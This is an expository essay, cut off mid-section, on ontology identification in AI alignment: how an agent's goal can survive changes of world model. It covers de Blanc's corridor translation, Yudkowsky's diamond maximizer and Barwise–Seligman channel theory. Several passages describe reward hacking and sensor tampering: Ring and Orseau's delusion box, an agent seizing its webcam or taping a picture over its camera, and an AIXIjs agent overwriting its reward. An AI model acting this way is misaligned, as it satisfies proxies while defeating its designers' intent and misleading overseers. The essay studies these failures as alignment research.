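# AI goals that survive changes of world model: channel theory, Dretske's account of information, and machine learning

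## What happens to a goal when the world model changes

Ontology identification is the problem of tying an artificial agent's goal to the right things in the world without knowing, when the goal is written, what terms the agent will later use to describe that world. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later gave the standard example, a machine that makes diamonds. *Ontological crisis*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, compares the problem to a believer's loss of faith. Goals that made sense to the believer may no longer make sense, and the person has to rebuild them.

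An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact version of the usual definitions. At each time step the world is in some state $z$, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, and takes an action that, together with chance, determines the next state. Its world model is its account of this process: how probable each observation is in each state, and how probable each next state is after each action. Its utility function $u$ assigns a number to every trajectory $\tau$, a complete sequence of states, observations and actions. The agent then picks the policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, that does best on average by its own model:

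$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

Here $Q_\pi$ is the probability distribution over trajectories that the model assigns to the policy. Every state comes from a fixed set $Z$. These states, and the objects and properties that make them up, are the agent's ontology.

In this picture the agent learns by shifting its probabilities among the members of $Z$, but it can still be wrong. Levine imagines a pizza drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Nothing is wrong with the drone's goal, and a better map would fix the error. An ontology shift is a more fundamental change because it replaces $Z$ itself. Levine sets such revisions aside as a complication, but concedes that real agents do revise their models.

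In de Blanc's example, an agent has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers taught it classical physics, so they defined its utility function over the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum mechanics. Its new set of states may contain no atoms, in which case the old function assigns no value to any of those states. The agent would then predict its surroundings better than before but could not rank any two outcomes.

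A goal can also fail without causing an error. If the new model still contains a quantity labelled "temperature", but the label now stands for the thermometer's reading instead of the movement of atoms, the old function will run, and the agent can satisfy it by holding a match under the thermometer.

Designers probably can't avoid these problems by building agents without world models, if the agents are to be any good. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. As Levine points out, the theorem doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally. A programmer would need to know this to attach a goal to the model.

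### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky gives his version of the problem in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website he founded. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. He picked diamond because its definition looks precise, since the amount of diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. If the program still pursues the wrong goal, the complexity of human values can't be the cause. Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent has no rivals and runs on a processor sealed off from the rest of the world.

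A goal about diamond can go wrong in two ways. The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since carbon is made of protons and other particles, protons are made of quarks, and nobody knows what, if anything, quarks are made of. Or the programmers may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model. A companion tutorial on LessWrong describes the first problem as binding a goal to an unknown territory and the second as binding it to an unknown map.

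Yudkowsky illustrates the territory problem with an agent whose programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent represents each atom as a record containing an integer for its kind (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Its utility function counts the type 6 records whose list contains exactly four other type 6 records. The agent then learns about nuclei. The common-sense response is to redefine "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" and adjust the utility function to match. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and his article doesn't propose a formula for it.

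What happens to a goal when the world model changes depends on how the agent works. Yudkowsky's test case is a variant of AIXI, the theoretical agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. The variant, AIXI-atomic, admits only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms. A fixed function can count the diamonds in each, but none of them contains a nucleus. After enough quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe containing an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the classical universe outside that computer. The utility function is still defined everywhere, but its value no longer has anything to do with diamonds.

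Admitting nuclear hypotheses while leaving the utility function alone does not help. When the agent compares actions $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$\sum_w P(w)\,[u(a,w) - u(b,w)]$$

over possible universes $w$. A universe drops out of this sum if its probability is zero. It drops out just as completely if $u$ is constant there, which is what happens when the function finds no type-6 records and returns 0 regardless. So the agent again acts only for the sake of the few improbable universes that have fundamental carbon in them.

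Yudkowsky argues that supplying today's physics instead of the physics of 1900 would not fix the defect, because people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and the design could fail in the same way at the next discovery.

Yudkowsky's more serious proposals begin by making hypotheses readable. In AIXI, a hypothesis is an arbitrary program, and there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds exist according to such a program. He suggests a "transparent prior", which admits only hypotheses in some richer language, such as causal models. Such a language can still fit any computable stream of data, and a goal can now refer to the cause of something. He expects a difficulty, though, because the best causal model might represent the environment only by simulating some other program, whose contents would be as opaque as before.

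Even when a model is readable, the agent still needs a way to find the diamonds in it. One method is to search for things that fit a description, such as being made of six particles of each of three kinds and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent can repeat the search whenever it revises its model, so nobody needs to know in advance where diamonds will appear in it. But the programmers have to guess well how the model will represent carbon, and a description in terms of protons may fail if the agent adopts a new physics.

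The other method is to give the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and have it look for whatever caused them. But the stone is only one of the causes. The light reflected off it, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics also helped to produce the pictures. Several sets of labelled data might together single out the stone, though Yudkowsky leaves open which sets would do it. He also reports a stranger worry from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that distant superintelligences could simulate many copies of the agent and so control what the most probable cause of its sensory data is.

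If a search returns several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers. Yudkowsky prefers this to having the agent optimize for a mixture of the candidates. But "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology. An agent that identifies its programmers as things made of carbon atoms may find none in a quantum universe, and the mechanism for correcting errors then fails for the same reason as the goal.

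The remaining proposal relies on the multi-level model a realistic agent would use. Such an agent would model an airplane in terms of wings, a chemical reaction in terms of atoms and a nuclear reactor in terms of nuclei, with links between the levels. A programmer could define the goal at the upper level, in terms of hard sparkly stuff, and the links would connect it to whatever that stuff turns out to be at the lower levels. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a formalism for probability on a multi-level model, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

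A working map would not settle everything either. Carbon-13 and carbon-14 have six protons, like ordinary carbon-12, but more neutrons, and someone still has to decide whether they count as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which more facts about brains will not answer alone. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he argues that if something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should by default go on valuing it under its new description. Someone who valued heat, for example, should value the disordered motion of particles. He grants that an agent could stop valuing heat altogether and still be consistent. So some part of rebinding is a choice of values, and we should not expect an account of reference to settle it.

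A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole problem comes from the choice of example, since nobody sensible would hand-code a utility function over a hard-coded physics. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could relearn it the same way under a new theory. I think the commenter is right about hand-coding.

But it leaves open what makes the relearned concept a concept of the same thing. This difficulty can arise even without new physics because, as Yudkowsky notes, an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it learns anything new about what diamonds are.

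### Goals over sensor inputs

AIXI itself never meets the problem, because its goal does not mention the outside world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an agent that starts with a probability for every computable environment and reward function, exponentially higher for simpler ones, and maximizes the total reward it expects. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a policy $\pi$ has the value

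$$V_\nu^\pi = \sum_{t} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is a history of actions and percepts up to time $t$, $\nu^\pi$ gives its probability, $\gamma_t$ discounts later rewards, and the reward $r_t$ is part of the percept. Hidden states appear nowhere. Whichever program currently predicts best, its output includes a reward in the same format, and the goal applies to it without translation.

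De Blanc concedes that this avoids ontological crises but finds it unsatisfactory, because people who build agents want changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent that wants pictures of diamonds will arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it those pictures.

Ring and Orseau turned this worry into a formal argument, which Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts. They give the agent a "delusion box", a function that alters observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it would average without the box. As the agent explores, the probability it assigns to the box's existence approaches 1, and using the box becomes the better choice. *AIXIjs* (2017),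 a software demonstration, illustrates the same behaviour in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent overwrite its reward signal with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$, which is far more than it could earn by the rules.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may call for goals that users can specify. Their functions still take histories of actions and percepts as input, so utility can depend on a diamond only through the diamond's effects on the sensors. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard instead computes utility from the agent's model of the environment and recomputes it whenever the model improves. That gives the agent a reason to seek accurate observations. But it also brings back the problem of ontology identification, because the procedure that computes the utility must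 find the same thing in every successive model.

### Six kinds of change

"The model changed" covers a good deal, and a method that copes with one sort of change may be helpless before another. Six sorts are worth keeping apart:

1. Renaming: the agent's code used 6 for carbon and now uses 14, and nothing else differs.
2. Splitting of a concept: "heat" turns out to have covered both the heat of a chili pepper and the heat of a fireplace.
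3. Cross-cutting concepts: an agent that sorted animals into sea and land animals now sorts them into mammals and non-mammals, which separates whales from cod and puts them with mice.
4. Disappearance of a concept: physicists give up the ether, and a goal about the ether has no object left.
5. Failure of a regularity in the world: smiling faces always came with the caption "happy", until the agent learned to edit captions.
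6. Internal drift with the world unchanged: the agent re-encodes "carbon" to save computation, and the programmers' pointer to the old encoding now picks out something else.

Renaming the symbols in a world model is trivial only if the goal was never stored as a label. De Blanc requires any translation between ontologies to depend on the structure of the models and ignore the labels. Internal drift resembles renaming, but the encoding can shift gradually, without the list of symbols to match up that a renamed model provides. The diamond maximizer faces several kinds of change at once, because carbon disappears as a basic element of the model and its nearest successor splits into isotopes.

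AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the ether and caption examples in episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022). He points out that an old concept may have one successor or several. Energy has a clear successor in relativity, while the everyday notion of temperature has two, a quantity in physics and a felt sensation. In the caption example, the face and the text are both still well defined, but they used to occur together, and the old rewards fit both equally well. Armstrong proposes that once the agent notices that the features no longer occur together, it should generate several candidates for what its reward meant.

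Armstrong had sorted ontological crises differently in a post that GreaterWrong dates to 13 October 2011. His informal typology grades them by what becomes of the agent. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, reproduces the table:

| Outcome for the agent | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes incomprehensible | Very unlikely | None |
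| Utility scrambled, agent cannot influence it | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Utility scrambled, agent can influence it | People may detect the change | Very high |
| Much noise added to utility | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Some noise added to utility | Some precautions may still work | High |

The six kinds classify crises by cause and Armstrong's table classifies them by effect, so crises of the same kind can belong in different rows of the table. A split concept, for example, might add a little noise to a goal or make it unrecognizable, depending on which half the goal follows. The table is useful for deciding how worried to be, but it comes too late for judging a proposed remedy, because nobody can place a crisis in a row until the damage is known.

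Pärnpuu's own classification is also based on the kind of change and is closer to the six. It separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes of context, and treats as a special case a goal whose object does not exist, such as finding a nonexistent sister. This special case is the same as disappearance. Renaming and internal drift don't fit the scheme well, because they can leave both the level of detail and the context unchanged.

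### Connections instead of symbols

The type-6 utility function failed because it consisted of a symbol that stood for carbon only because of the model around it. An alternative is to define the goal by reliable connections. Diamonds scratch glass, bend light strongly and burn to carbon dioxide. When the programmers wrote their goal, the agent's type-6 records also varied with the presence of such stones. The goal would then be whatever those effects and records were connected to, however the agent later describes it. The philosopher Fred Dretske based an account of information on lawlike connections of this sort, and Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman developed channel theory, a mathematical treatment of them.

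Both rely on a distinction between tokens and types. A token is a particular thing, situation or event, such as this stone on this bench this morning. A type is a property or category that classifies tokens, such as "diamond" or "harder than glass". (Programmers use "token" for other things, including the fragments of text that language models process.) In channel theory, a formal classification consists of tokens, types and a record of which token is of which type.

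An ontology shift replaces types, the categories an agent uses, more readily than tokens, the particular things it classifies. Before the discovery of nuclei, the agent classified the stone as a lattice of type-6 atoms, and afterwards it classified the same stone as a lattice of six-proton nuclei. An agent that keeps track of particular stones can compare its old and new classifications of them, so it doesn't have to assume that the symbol 6 still means what it did.

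However, a change of world model can also remove tokens. De Blanc remarks that atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum view of the world, so a goal anchored to individual atoms could lose its tokens along with its types. This is less likely to happen with stones. A harder problem is that the agent's records are reliably connected with the webcam image as well as with the stone, and the training data contain no case of one without the other.

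## A corridor that turns out longer: translating a utility function by matching dynamics

De Blanc translates a utility function by comparing how the old and new models behave. A state in the new model gets an old state's utility if it responds to the agent's actions in much the same way and produces much the same sensor readings. He admits that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he tests it on one example, an agent in a corridor.

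The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models, world models with a finite number $n$ of hidden states in which the sensor reading depends only on the current state. Each action $x$ has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $x$ leads from state $j$ to state $i$. A single output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each possible reading in each state, with one row per reading. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ must have the same actions and readings, because he treats these as fixed properties of the agent's body.

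What he wants is a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, meaning that it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states instead of a single counterpart. The utility of a new state $s'$ is then the average utility of the old states that it might correspond to:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to ignore the labels on states and sets two further conditions. If the models are isomorphic (identical apart from their labels), $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be one. He expects the last condition to matter in practice because both models describe the same reality, and so should resemble it and each other. This is a strong assumption, because AIXI-atomic's classical universe predicts the same webcam images as a quantum universe but has very different contents.

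An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ even though it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. So $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and the same should hold in the other direction. The readings should also agree, with $A_0\phi$ close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

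He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which scores how badly a distribution $q$ approximates a distribution $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. If $p$ makes an outcome certain and $q$ gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows, it is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses the maps that minimize

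$$\begin{aligned}&\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right]\\ &\quad + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})\end{aligned}$$

(The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in front of each output matrix, which makes the multiplication impossible. The version above follows his prose.)

### Four places become five

In the example, the agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0,0,0,1)$. The model is deterministic, so every entry in its matrices is 0 or 1. In the matrix for moving right, the columns for the third and fourth places both have their 1 in the fourth row, because a step right from either place leaves the agent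 at the right end. The output matrix $A_0$ has one row for each observation. From top to bottom, the rows are $(1,0,0,0)$ for seeing the left end, $(0,1,1,0)$ for seeing neither end, and $(0,0,0,1)$ for seeing the right end.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right-hand end. He allows, though he considers it a stretch, that the agent might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

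No exact match exists. Crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four, so every new place differs from every old place in its distance to at least one end. De Blanc therefore searched by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The method can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so he ran it ten times. The best result gave the following probabilities for $\phi$, where each row of the table is a column of the matrix:

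| From | To old 1 | To old 2 | To old 3 | To old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For $\phi^{-1}$, the probabilities were:

| From | To new 1 | To new 2 | To new 3 | To new 4 | To new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
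| Old 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end maps to the corresponding end, and the new middle place maps about equally to the two old middle places. The translated utility is $(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the agent goes to the right end, as it should.

The simulation is poor away from the ends. A step right from the second new place leads to the third, but predicting this step through the old model gives the third place a probability of only 0.283 and the fourth 0.715. If $\phi^{-1}$ had sent the old third place entirely to the new fourth, the prediction would have given the true outcome zero probability and the divergence would have been infinite, so the search found a $\phi^{-1}$ that leaves some probability on the new third place.

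De Blanc remarks that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to the identity matrix, so a round trip between the models loses little information. This holds for the old states, each of which comes back as itself with a probability of at least 0.85. (One column of his printed $\phi\phi^{-1}$ adds up to 1.136 rather than 1, and multiplying the maps gives 0.001 where he prints 0.137.) It holds less well for the new states, since the middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

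The goal survives because of the sensors. The utility function $(0,0,0,1)$ is identical to the bottom row of $A_0$, which gives the probability of seeing the right end from each place. The translated utility is therefore the bottom row of $A_0\phi$, and the objective favours a $\phi$ that brings $A_0\phi$ close to $A_1$. In both models the agent sees the right end when it stands there and nowhere else, and this regularity fixes the goal without the transition matrices. But de Blanc could have got the same result by rewarding the agent for the sensor reading, which is the kind of goal he finds unsatisfactory.

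A goal with more than one plausible translation is a harder test. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, the third place is two steps from the left end, but the fourth is one step from the right. De Blanc's map gives the translated utility $(0,0,0.496,1,0)$, with full utility for the fourth place and about half for the third. That is a reasonable compromise, though nothing in the agent's goal favoured measuring from the right end over measuring from the left.

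The same reliance on sensors causes trouble when a regularity fails. Suppose the new model also includes a state in which the agent stands in the middle of the corridor with a picture of the right end taped over its camera. In the old model, only the state for the right end produced that reading. $\phi$ must give that old state some probability, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite, and the sensor term is smallest when $\phi$ gives it all the probability. The transition matrices may favor a lower probability, because walking away from the picture does not work like walking away from the real end, but they cannot reduce it to zero. The agent therefore gets at least some of the utility of reaching the end by taping up the picture.

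### A corridor without markers

Suppose every place in the corridor looks the same. The agent can still tell the ends apart, because repeatedly moving right takes it to one end and repeatedly moving left takes it to the other. A map that reversed the corridor would predict that "right" moves the agent left, and the divergence would be infinite. So labelled actions are enough to orient the map of this corridor.

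They are no longer enough if the actions are also mirror-symmetric. Suppose the agent can only stay put or step to a neighbouring place at random. Let $P$ be the matrix that reverses the order of the four old places. Reversal leaves the old model unchanged: $PT_0^xP^{-1} = T_0^x$ for both actions, and $A_0P = A_0$. If we replace $\phi$ with $P\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ with $\phi^{-1}P^{-1}$, the reversals cancel in the parts of the objective that translate predictions from the old model. In the parts that translate predictions from the new model, they reorder the rows or columns of both matrices in the same way, so the divergence doesn't change. The reversed maps therefore score exactly as well as the originals. If $\phi$ matches each end to the corresponding end, the original map gives the translated utility $(0,0,0,0,1)$ and the reversed one gives $(1,0,0,0,0)$.

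The same tie occurs whenever the old model has a symmetry that the goal lacks. More experiments would not break it, since they only make the new model's matrices more accurate. Averaging the two maps would give each end a utility of one half, leaving the agent indifferent between the end it was meant to reach and the opposite end. The tie also occurs in a corridor with ordinary left and right moves if the agent doesn't know which new action corresponds to which old one. This could happen after someone replaces its motors, a case that de Blanc leaves for later work.

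A symmetry of a model, or automorphism, is a structure-preserving map from the model to itself. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) cites a proof by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran that finding the exact symmetries of a decision process is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. A designer may therefore struggle to tell whether a large model contains a symmetry that could redirect the goal.

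An experiment in imitation learning shows this ambiguity. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to copy an expert with a different body. They compared distances among the expert's states and actions with distances among the learner's, without directly matching one's states to the other's. They proved that under suitable conditions this recovers the optimal behaviour only up to isometry, a transformation such as a reflection that preserves all distances. When a two-legged walker learned from a running cheetah, it moved forward in some training runs and backward in others, depending on the random seed. Both gaits matched the cheetah's pattern of movement, but only moving forward was optimal.

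More shared tasks can narrow the choice. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines an alignment as a map between two decision processes that preserves their dynamics and optimal behaviour. Several alignments may fit one task, but usually fewer fit a whole set. Each extra task requires demonstrations in both domains, so somebody must already know what counts as success at that task in each. Another remedy is to supply known pairs of matching points, an option that the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for matching spaces of different kinds. In the symmetric corridor, one pair would be enough unless it involved the middle place, which stays where it is when the corridor is reversed. For example, if the agent knew it was at the right end when it changed models, this would link the old right end to a place in the new model.

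### Bisimulation needs something to compare

De Blanc took mutual simulation from computer science, where it is called bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explain that two states are bisimilar if each can match every transition of the other and the resulting states are also bisimilar. If the states carry rewards, the immediate rewards must also be equal for every action. This standard is too strict for models estimated from data, because a tiny change in one probability can make two practically identical states count as different. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace it with a distance between states that changes smoothly with the probabilities.

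Their distance applies within one decision process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to two, which at first looks like just what an agent changing its ontology needs. For a state $s$ with action $a$ in one process and a state $s'$ with action $a'$ in the other, they compute

$$|R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_1(\cdot|s,a),\,P_2(\cdot|s',a')\big)$$

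where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $W_1$ is the least cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other. The cost of moving probability between two states is the distance being defined, so the definition is recursive. The resulting distance limits how much the best achievable value can differ between the two states.

But the agent lacks $R_2$, the goal in the new model. Leaving out the reward term doesn't help, since all the distances then become zero. In the simplest example in Ferns and colleagues' paper, all four states are bisimilar if none has a reward. De Blanc avoids zero distances everywhere because he compares sensor readings and requires the two maps to recover transitions between particular states, a stronger condition than bisimulation.

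Tao and colleagues' result could still be useful after a translation. If the agent defines $R_2$ by giving each new state the reward of its old counterpart, their bound limits how much it would lose by following its old plans in the new model, but would not show whether the counterparts were the right ones. Matching actions by label can also mislead. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that actions with the same label may behave very differently from different states. A looser variant of bisimulation drops the requirement that labels match, but in a corridor with plain left and right moves, that would again allow the reversed map.

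### Objections to the map

Colthurst (2013) raised what he called a small quibble and a big one in a blog post (listed on GreaterWrong under 31 October 2018, when it reached the forum). The small quibble is that the agent shouldn't have to construct $\phi$ at all, because evidence strong enough to change its ontology would usually suggest a map as well. Special relativity, for instance, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and also supplied the new rule for combining them.

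Work on causal abstraction, which relates causal models of one system at different levels of detail, starts from such a map. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) uses a known map to transfer what an agent has learned about its choices from a coarse model to a fine one or back, even when the two have different variables. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) applies the same framework to find good policies in a realistic model that takes a lot of computation by running one that takes less. These methods help once somebody has the map. Colthurst's point is plausible for scientific theories that people build on earlier ones, but less plausible for a network that learns a new representation from scratch.

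Colthurst's main quibble is with what happens after the agent has $\phi$. Suppose the agent thought its world was a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and valued each position by its number. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and maps each to the old position given by its tens digit. The translated utility rises in steps, so moving from 43 to 49 gains nothing, but moving from 49 to 50 gains a whole unit. Colthurst thinks the agent would want something smooth instead, such as the position divided by ten.

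A commenter replied that de Blanc's $\phi$ is stochastic, so the translated utility is an average and need not jump. In the corridor, for example, if the agent had valued its four places at 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's map would give the five new places utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which rise at every step, though unevenly. But this shows only that such a map can smooth a utility function. The amount of smoothing depends on how badly the two models fit together, which has no obvious connection with how the agent's values ought to be spread over the new states.

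Colthurst would instead give the agent a prior over utility functions. The agent would choose the most probable function for which each old state's utility equals the average utility of the new states mapped to it. In his example, dividing the position by ten gives averages that differ from the old utilities by a constant 0.45, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. The prior would express "meta-preferences", such as a preference for utility functions that are smooth, simple or symmetrical. Colthurst thinks mathematics can only partly guide the choice of meta-preferences. If an agent is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, only its meta-preferences, or what it learns about exchanging the two, can determine whether it should be risk-averse about the second. In the unmarked corridor, a preference for symmetry would break the tie by valuing both ends equally, which would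 discard the original preference for the right end.

Readers had other doubts when the paper first appeared. In the 2011 forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, opened by jimrandomh, one commenter thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies raised so many philosophical problems that specific algorithms were "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, since $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ generally differ, and wondered whether this asymmetry might make an agent's changes of ontology erratic. The objective favours neither model, because it includes a translation in each direction. But it doesn't guarantee that an agent that goes through two shifts will end up with the same goal as one that makes the whole change at once.

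The method also produces a translation when an old concept has no counterpart in the new model. Each column of $\phi$ must add up to one, so every new state is matched to some mixture of old ones. A goal about the ether would still be translated into a utility function over a world without ether. A large remaining divergence might be a warning, though de Blanc doesn't propose a threshold.

Another objection is that an agent with a fixed prior, such as AIXI-atomic, would never face de Blanc's problem, because it never abandons its ontology. It either becomes increasingly confused or models the new physics in its old terms, and its utility function still applies. The objection is correct about such agents, and de Blanc's switch from $O_0$ to $O_1$ is partly a simplification. In practice, he expects an agent to spread its probability over many ontologies. Before anyone turns the agent on, the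 programmer would write a utility function for one ontology and a procedure for translating it to all the others. The agent would then always have a utility function, but any mistake in the translation would be present from the start.

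## A flashlight and its switch: goals in the channel theory of Barwise and Seligman

De Blanc matched the states of one model with the states of another. His maps do not record which particular things were in those states, so a mirror image of a corridor could score as well as the corridor itself. Channel theory includes the particular things as well as their states. In *Information Flow* (1997), Barwise and Seligman wanted to explain how one thing can carry information about another. Their running example is the flashlight of Judith, a mountaineer who gets lost on her way down. She flashes SOS at twilight, a hiker called Miranda sees it and phones for help, and a helicopter finds the right slope.

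The pilot knows where to look because a chain of regularities links Judith's thumb to the pilot's map. Suppose Miranda had instead seen moonlight on a waterfall, which happened to flicker in the same pattern while Judith was in trouble. Miranda's belief would have been true, but Barwise and Seligman deny that she would have had information. They say the same of a longer run of luck, in which moonlit water and overzealous hikers happen to save climbers for months. An agent that learned only from the record of rescues could not distinguish such a run from a real connection. So a fixed set of training data cannot establish everything that a goal defined by real connections depends on.

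### Tokens, types and connections

The notation $a \vDash_A \alpha$ means that token $a$ is of type $\alpha$ in classification $A$. In Barwise and Seligman's classification of flashlight bulbs, each token is a bulb at a particular time, and the types are LIT, UNLIT and LIVE (able to light).

A constraint is a regularity among types. If $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ are sets of types, $\Gamma \vdash \Delta$ means that every token of all the types in $\Gamma$ is also of at least one type in $\Delta$. For example, $\text{LIT} \vdash \text{LIVE}$ means that every lit bulb is live. The constraint $\text{LIT}, \text{UNLIT} \vdash$, with nothing on the right, means that no bulb is both lit and unlit.

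Probability theory mostly works with types alone. It treats the event of throwing a seven with two dice as a set of six outcomes, a type that any number of throws can share. Barwise and Seligman argue that a theory of information also needs the throws themselves, because particular things carry information about other particular things. For example, a wall switch turns on the particular lamp wired to it, and a photograph carries information about the person who stood in front of the camera, even if that person has a double.

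An infomorphism relates two classifications, often one of a part and one of a whole. Let $A$ classify bulbs and let $C$ classify whole flashlights, each at a particular time. An infomorphism $f$ from $A$ to $C$ is a pair of maps. The type map $f^{\wedge}$ translates each type of bulb into a type of flashlight, so LIT might become "current flows through the filament". The token map $f^{\vee}$ runs the other way and takes each flashlight to its bulb. For every flashlight $c$ and every type of bulb $\alpha$, the maps must satisfy

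$$f^{\vee}(c) \vDash_A \alpha \quad \text{if and only if} \quad c \vDash_C f^{\wedge}(\alpha)$$

In the example, a flashlight's bulb is lit exactly when current flows through its filament. The token map goes from whole to part because every flashlight in $C$ has a bulb, but a spare bulb in a drawer isn't part of any flashlight.

A channel consists of several infomorphisms into one classification, called the core. Here the core is $C$, and a second infomorphism $g$ goes to $C$ from a classification of switches with types ON and OFF. The tokens of the core are flashlights, which are connections because each joins one bulb to one switch. If a flashlight in the core connects a switch to a bulb, and the core has the constraint $g^{\wedge}(\text{ON}) \vdash f^{\wedge}(\text{LIT})$, then the switch's being on carries the information that the bulb is lit.

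Information in this sense is always true. If the switch is on, the flashlight is of type $g^{\wedge}(\text{ON})$. By the constraint, it is also of type $f^{\wedge}(\text{LIT})$, so its bulb is lit.

### Two rules for moving constraints

It would be more convenient to have constraints about bulbs and switches directly. Barwise and Seligman therefore form a "sum" classification whose tokens are all pairs of a bulb and a switch, whether or not they belong together. An infomorphism $h$ from the sum to the core takes each flashlight to its own bulb and switch. Two rules move constraints along $h$:

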